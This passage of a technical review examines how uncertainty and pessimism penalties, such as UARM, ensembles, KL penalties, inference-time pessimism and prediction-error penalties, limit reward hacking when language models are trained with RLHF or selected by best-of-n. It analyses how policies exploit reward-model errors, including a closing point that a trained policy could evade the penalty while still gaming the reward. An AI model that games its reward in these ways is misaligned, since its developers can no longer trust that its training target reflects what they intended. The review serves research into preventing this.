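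In one example, there are four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, and a long, repetitive one mistakenly scores 20. The group mean is 9, so standard GRPO gives the good answer an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one 1.66. Suppose UARM assigns a noise variance of 100 to the bad answer and zero to the others. This greatly reduces the bad answer's advantage, to 0.40, but it also lowers the good answer's, to −0.23, because UARM still compares the good answer with the unweighted mean and now divides by a smaller number.

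Weighting the mean by reliability would help. The other three scores average 5.3, so the good answer would be above average without the unreliable score. The per-prompt baseline in the theory behind RAPO has this effect.

The conversion from width to variance also appears to contain an error. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, a 90% interval is 3.29 wide. Pan and colleagues divide the full width by 1.645 and square the result, which gives a variance of 4. Dividing half the width instead would give the correct value of 1. UARM therefore overstates the noise variance fourfold when the intervals are accurate, and it will ignore groups more often than intended.

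The experiments in the June 2026 paper test the reward model without training a policy. On three datasets, the researchers selected the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals and measured how well the reward model predicted the ratings of those responses. UARM explained 54%, 79% and 98.5% of the variation, compared with 53%, 77% and 95.5% for the best alternatives. The abstract mentions less reward hacking and better alignment, but Pan and colleagues leave evaluating online RLHF to future work. The test responses came from the same datasets as the training data, so the results do not show whether the intervals widen when a policy begins to exploit the reward model.

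### Tuned KL penalties and lost opportunities

Coste et al. and Dai et al. each varied the KL coefficient and found that their methods still had an advantage. The advantage shrinks as the KL penalty grows, because a policy close to the reference has little opportunity to exploit reward errors. On the summarising task, Zhai et al. obtained higher gold scores than ordinary RLHF at a lower KL divergence, so that gain was not simply the result of moving further from the reference policy.

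A fixed penalty does not transfer reliably between settings. UWO with λ = 0.1 strongly limited disagreement in Coste and colleagues' experiments but hardly changed the degradation risk in the 2026 comparison with RAPO. Differences in reward scale could explain this.

Pessimism can also make a policy miss useful reward. Coste and colleagues warn that the worst-case rule sometimes does this because it is very conservative, and Zhai and colleagues suggest that their penalty discourages unfamiliar answers whether they are good or bad. The main results in all these papers are rewards and win rates, which do not measure how varied a policy's answers are, so a policy could score well after learning to give one safe kind of answer to most prompts.

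*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training amplifies reward hacking when reasoning models are later trained online. Conservative training here means DPO with a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference whether or not the reward is uncertain. The result is therefore evidence of a risk from strong KL penalties, but it doesn't show whether uncertainty penalties have the same effect.

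### What the gold models can detect

The experiments differ considerably in how they judge the trained policy.

| Experiment | Policy size | Reward-model size | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 1.4B | 7M to 1.3B | 7B reward model |
| Zhai and colleagues, summaries | 1.3B | 350M | 6B reward model |
| Zhai and colleagues, assistant | 7B | 7B | 3B reward model |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulation | 7B | 7B | 13B reward model |
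| Zhang and colleagues, human preferences | 7B | 7B | GPT-4 and human labelling |
| Liu and colleagues | about 7B | none | GPT-4 |
| Dai and colleagues | 7B | 0.8B to 2.7B | 8B reward model |

A gold model can share the proxy's errors, and the judge that Eisenstein and colleagues used probably did. If both overrate long answers, a policy will appear to improve as its answers get longer.

Zhai and colleagues' assistant experiment is especially vulnerable to this problem. Its judge had fewer than half as many parameters as the reward model it was checking, and its training data included the same collection of conversations. Dai and colleagues trained their gold model on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, so the reward they treat as true is another model's approximation of GPT-4's judgements.

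Random label noise does not make the simulations much more realistic. Coste and colleagues flipped labels independently of the answers, but human annotators may share a preference for confident or detailed answers. An ensemble's disagreement would not reveal that shared preference.

None of the experiments in the table uses a rubric or an automatic checker as the training reward. Liu and colleagues report gains on mathematics and coding problems, but they trained their models on preference pairs. These results offer little guidance on how large a penalty should be for long reasoning or agent tasks, where a single response can contain thousands of tokens and any step may contain an error.

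## Does pessimism help when the best of many sampled answers is chosen?

Pessimism helps most when the reward model is weak and there are many answers to choose from. With a good reward model, or a well-chosen number of answers, picking the highest-scoring answer works about as well and sometimes better.

### Best-of-n as a policy

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from the reference policy, involves no training. But the answers it keeps follow a new distribution, so it defines a policy. To find how far this policy is from the reference, let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For one random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of n answers, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so

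KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which researchers used to treat as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The formula exceeds the true KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer, so it is accurate when every answer is very unlikely, as with most long texts.

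The KL divergence grows slowly with n, but best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely. The coefficient C_π = E_π[π/π_ref] limits how much reward errors can grow under a new policy. It can reach n²/(2n − 1), which is 8.3 for n = 16 and 500 for n = 1,000. This maximum follows from a bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

Drawing more samples also raises the chance of including an overestimated answer. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, with a true and estimated reward of 0.8, and the rest are bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores the bad answers correctly, except for one in every 1,000 of all answers, which it scores as 1. The average true reward is 0.40 for a single answer and 0.79 for the best of 16. For the best of 1,000 it is only 0.29, because there is a 63% chance that the sample contains an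 overestimated answer.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection rules, and presents an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding the setting that avoids the fall. However, whether the fall occurs depends on the errors. It does not occur in the earlier case, where the errors and true rewards are independent and Gaussian.

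### How many answers are too many?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n can fall short of a comparison policy. Let m be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers, and let C be the comparison policy's value of the coefficient above. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most of order

C/n + √(n·m)

up to logarithmic factors. The first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to include a good answer. The second rises because selection favours overestimated answers. If C = 10 and the typical error √m is 0.01, the terms balance at n = 100, where each equals 0.1. At n = 10,000 the second term reaches 1, and the bound is useless.

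Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the loss does grow like √(n·m). The lowest loss any method can guarantee is of order √(C·m), about 0.03 in this example. Best-of-n cannot always reach it, even with the ideal n.

Best-of-n with a suitable n is nearly optimal when the comparison policy makes no answer much more likely than C times its reference probability. Questions with right and wrong answers are the main example. If 10% of the reference policy's answers are correct, a policy that samples only from those makes each of them ten times as likely, and C is also 10.

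### Inference-time pessimism

For other cases, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that applies χPO's chi-squared penalty without any training. It aims to sample from

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max((R(x, y) − t)/β, 0)

where the threshold t makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw n answers from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the t for which the average of max((R − t)/β, 0) over these answers is 1.
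3. Go through a second batch of n answers in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to max((R − t)/β, 0). The scaling ensures that an answer with the highest possible reward is always accepted.
4. Return the first accepted answer, or one further sample if the algorithm accepts none.

In the earlier example with β = 0.1, t is about 0.60. Good answers become twice as likely as under the reference policy, overrated ones become four times as likely, and the other bad answers have zero probability. The overrated answers have a total probability of 0.4%, and the average true reward is about 0.80. Drawing more answers does not change these figures, and the algorithm accepts an answer after about four draws on average.

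The number of samples and the degree of caution are now separate settings. For a fixed β and a large enough n, the loss is at most of order

√(C·m) + β·C + m/β

which does not depend on n. Choosing β = √(m/C) gives the best possible order, √(C·m), but developers rarely know m or C. Huang and colleagues call the method scaling-monotonic, meaning that performance never drops below the guaranteed level as n grows. It can still fall towards that level if it starts above it.

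The chi-squared penalty also saves computation. The accept-or-reject procedure needs about 1/β samples, up to a logarithmic factor, whereas the same procedure for a KL penalty can need exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, 1/β is 10 and exp(1/β) is about 22,000.

The algorithm's protection comes from limiting how much more likely any answer can become. It does not estimate the uncertainty of individual answers, so it gives a familiar answer and a strange one the same weight if their scores are equal.

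### Results with 8,192 answers

Huang and colleagues tested four reward models, with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and on college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. The table shows the relative change in Mistral-7B's accuracy compared with its accuracy from a single answer. Best-of-n used n = 8,192, and the pessimistic method used the best β for each case.

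| Task and reward model | Best-of-n | Inference-time pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST (1.4B) | −12% | +4% |
| GSM8K, ARMO-RM (8B) | +64% | +53% |
| MATH, OASST (1.4B) | −20% | +10% |
| MATH, ARMO-RM (8B) | +102% | +91% |

The comparisons that choose the best of many sampled answers include four of the policies and cover 44 combinations of policy, task and reward model. Pessimism was ahead in 20 of 22 combinations with the two smaller reward models, but in only 8 of 22 with the two larger ones. Many of the differences are within the margin of error.

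The comparison also favours pessimism because only β was tuned. When Huang and colleagues tuned n as well, the two methods performed similarly. They attribute this to scoring answers only as right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal. They expect pessimism to have a larger advantage when the quality of a whole proof counts, but did not test this.

### Caution towards unfamiliar answers

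In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that the chi-squared method is too conservative, and they penalise individual answers instead. Their method reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, where an agent explores by seeking out situations it predicts badly.

A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the features that the reward model computes in its first ten layers. It trains on up to 5,000 of the language model's ordinary answers to GSM8K training questions, with no labels for correctness. If h(x, y) is the reward model's feature vector and P(x, y) is the prediction, the adjusted reward is

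R(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − h(x, y)‖²

The prediction error should be small for answers like those in the training set and large for unfamiliar ones. The method then picks the answer with the highest adjusted reward.

The experiments sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, most of them outside mathematics. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

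| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the final accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also report a 15.5% improvement, but they compare their method's peak accuracy with the final accuracy from using the reward alone.

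A strong penalty improved accuracy much more than a weak one. In the experiments, λ appears to be a mixing weight, since λ = 1 means selecting by the penalty alone. Setting λ to 0.2 raised the final GSM8K accuracy from 71.2% to 72.5%, while 0.8 raised it to 81.0%.

### Are unusual answers unreliable?

Pessimism rests on the assumption that the reward model tends to overrate unfamiliar answers. The results on the two harder tasks do not test this directly, because selection there worked best using the penalty alone, without the reward score. That is evidence that familiar-looking answers were more often marked correct, which could be true even if the reward model were equally accurate on all answers.

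Formatting explains at least some of the effect. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final answer after four hash marks. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marks first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer with the marks from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems most answers contain the right result, and that the penalty filters out those in the wrong format. Grading the answers regardless of format would show how much of the gain remains.

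The choice of network also affects which answers count as unfamiliar. When the predictor was trained to match a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's features, final accuracy was at most 74.9%. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more accurately but led to lower final accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for smaller ones), probably because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well.

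The accompanying theorem treats answers as Gaussian feature vectors. It assumes that true reward depends only on familiar features and that the reward model's errors come only from unfamiliar ones, assumptions the experiment would need to establish. An unfamiliar feature therefore can never make an answer better. In this setting, if the errors have the same variance as the true reward, best-of-n obtains 71% of the best available reward at every n, while the pessimistic rule's share approaches 100%. But the true reward under best-of-n still rises with n, so the theorem does not explain the decline in the experiments.

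Other work suggests that the assumption holds only in some cases. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) finds in theory that light-tailed rewards favour optimism, because a very high score may reflect a very good answer, while heavy-tailed rewards require pessimism. Its method estimates how heavy the tail is for each prompt and adjusts the selection rule to match. *SCATR* (2026) tested choosing answers by the language model's confidence in its own tokens and found this close to choosing at random.

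### A lower bound from annotator-aware inference

Liu and colleagues apply a lower confidence bound to best-of-n, using their model of annotators who differ in reliability. Their pessimistic best-of-n rule picks the answer with the highest value of

θ̂·φ − q · √(φᵀVφ/M)

where φ is the answer's feature vector, θ̂ is the vector of estimated reward weights and M is the number of preference comparisons. The matrix V is the inverse of the Fisher information about θ, after allowing for the unknown reliabilities, and q sets the confidence level.

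Their theorem bounds the average loss relative to the truly best sampled answer. The bound shrinks as 1/√M and depends on how well the comparisons cover those best answers. The number of sampled answers does not appear in the bound, because one confidence region for θ covers every possible answer. However, this region needs a large q. With the 2,048 features in their experiment and δ = 5%, the earlier formula √p + √(2 ln(1/δ)) gives q ≈ 48, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval.

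The published bound also averages the best answers' features over prompts before measuring their uncertainty. Because the rule penalises each answer separately, the uncertainty must be measured for each answer first and then averaged, which gives a larger bound. In the published order, if two equally common prompts had best answers with opposite features, the features would cancel and the bound would be zero, however few comparisons there were.

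In the experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, served as the judge. The table gives the judge's average score for the selected answers.

| Answers per prompt | Best-of-n | Pessimistic best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

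The pessimistic rule scored higher every time, by 0.7% to 2.2%, but Liu and colleagues give no margins of error. It did not prevent overoptimisation, as both rules' scores fell by about 50 points between 40 and 128 answers. Adding the lower bound to three other versions of best-of-n improved the score in 12 of 15 comparisons.

### What a fixed policy makes visible

In a training experiment, a penalty changes the policy, which also changes the answers, the KL divergence and the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates. In a selection experiment, researchers can apply every rule to the same answers, so differences in the results come from the rules. Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per prompt and drew repeated samples from them, which let them vary n and β without retraining.

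Because the set of answers is fixed, researchers can also grade every candidate, including those the penalty rejects, and count how often it discards a correct answer in favour of a wrong one. After training, they can't count the good answers that a cautious policy never learned to write, because those answers don't appear in its samples.

Best-of-n sampling cannot show whether a policy trained against the penalty would learn to avoid it. It only selects from answers the reference policy already produces, and even with 512 answers its KL divergence from that policy is at most 5.2 nats. A policy trained against a prediction-error penalty could learn to write answers that have low prediction error but still exploit the reward model.
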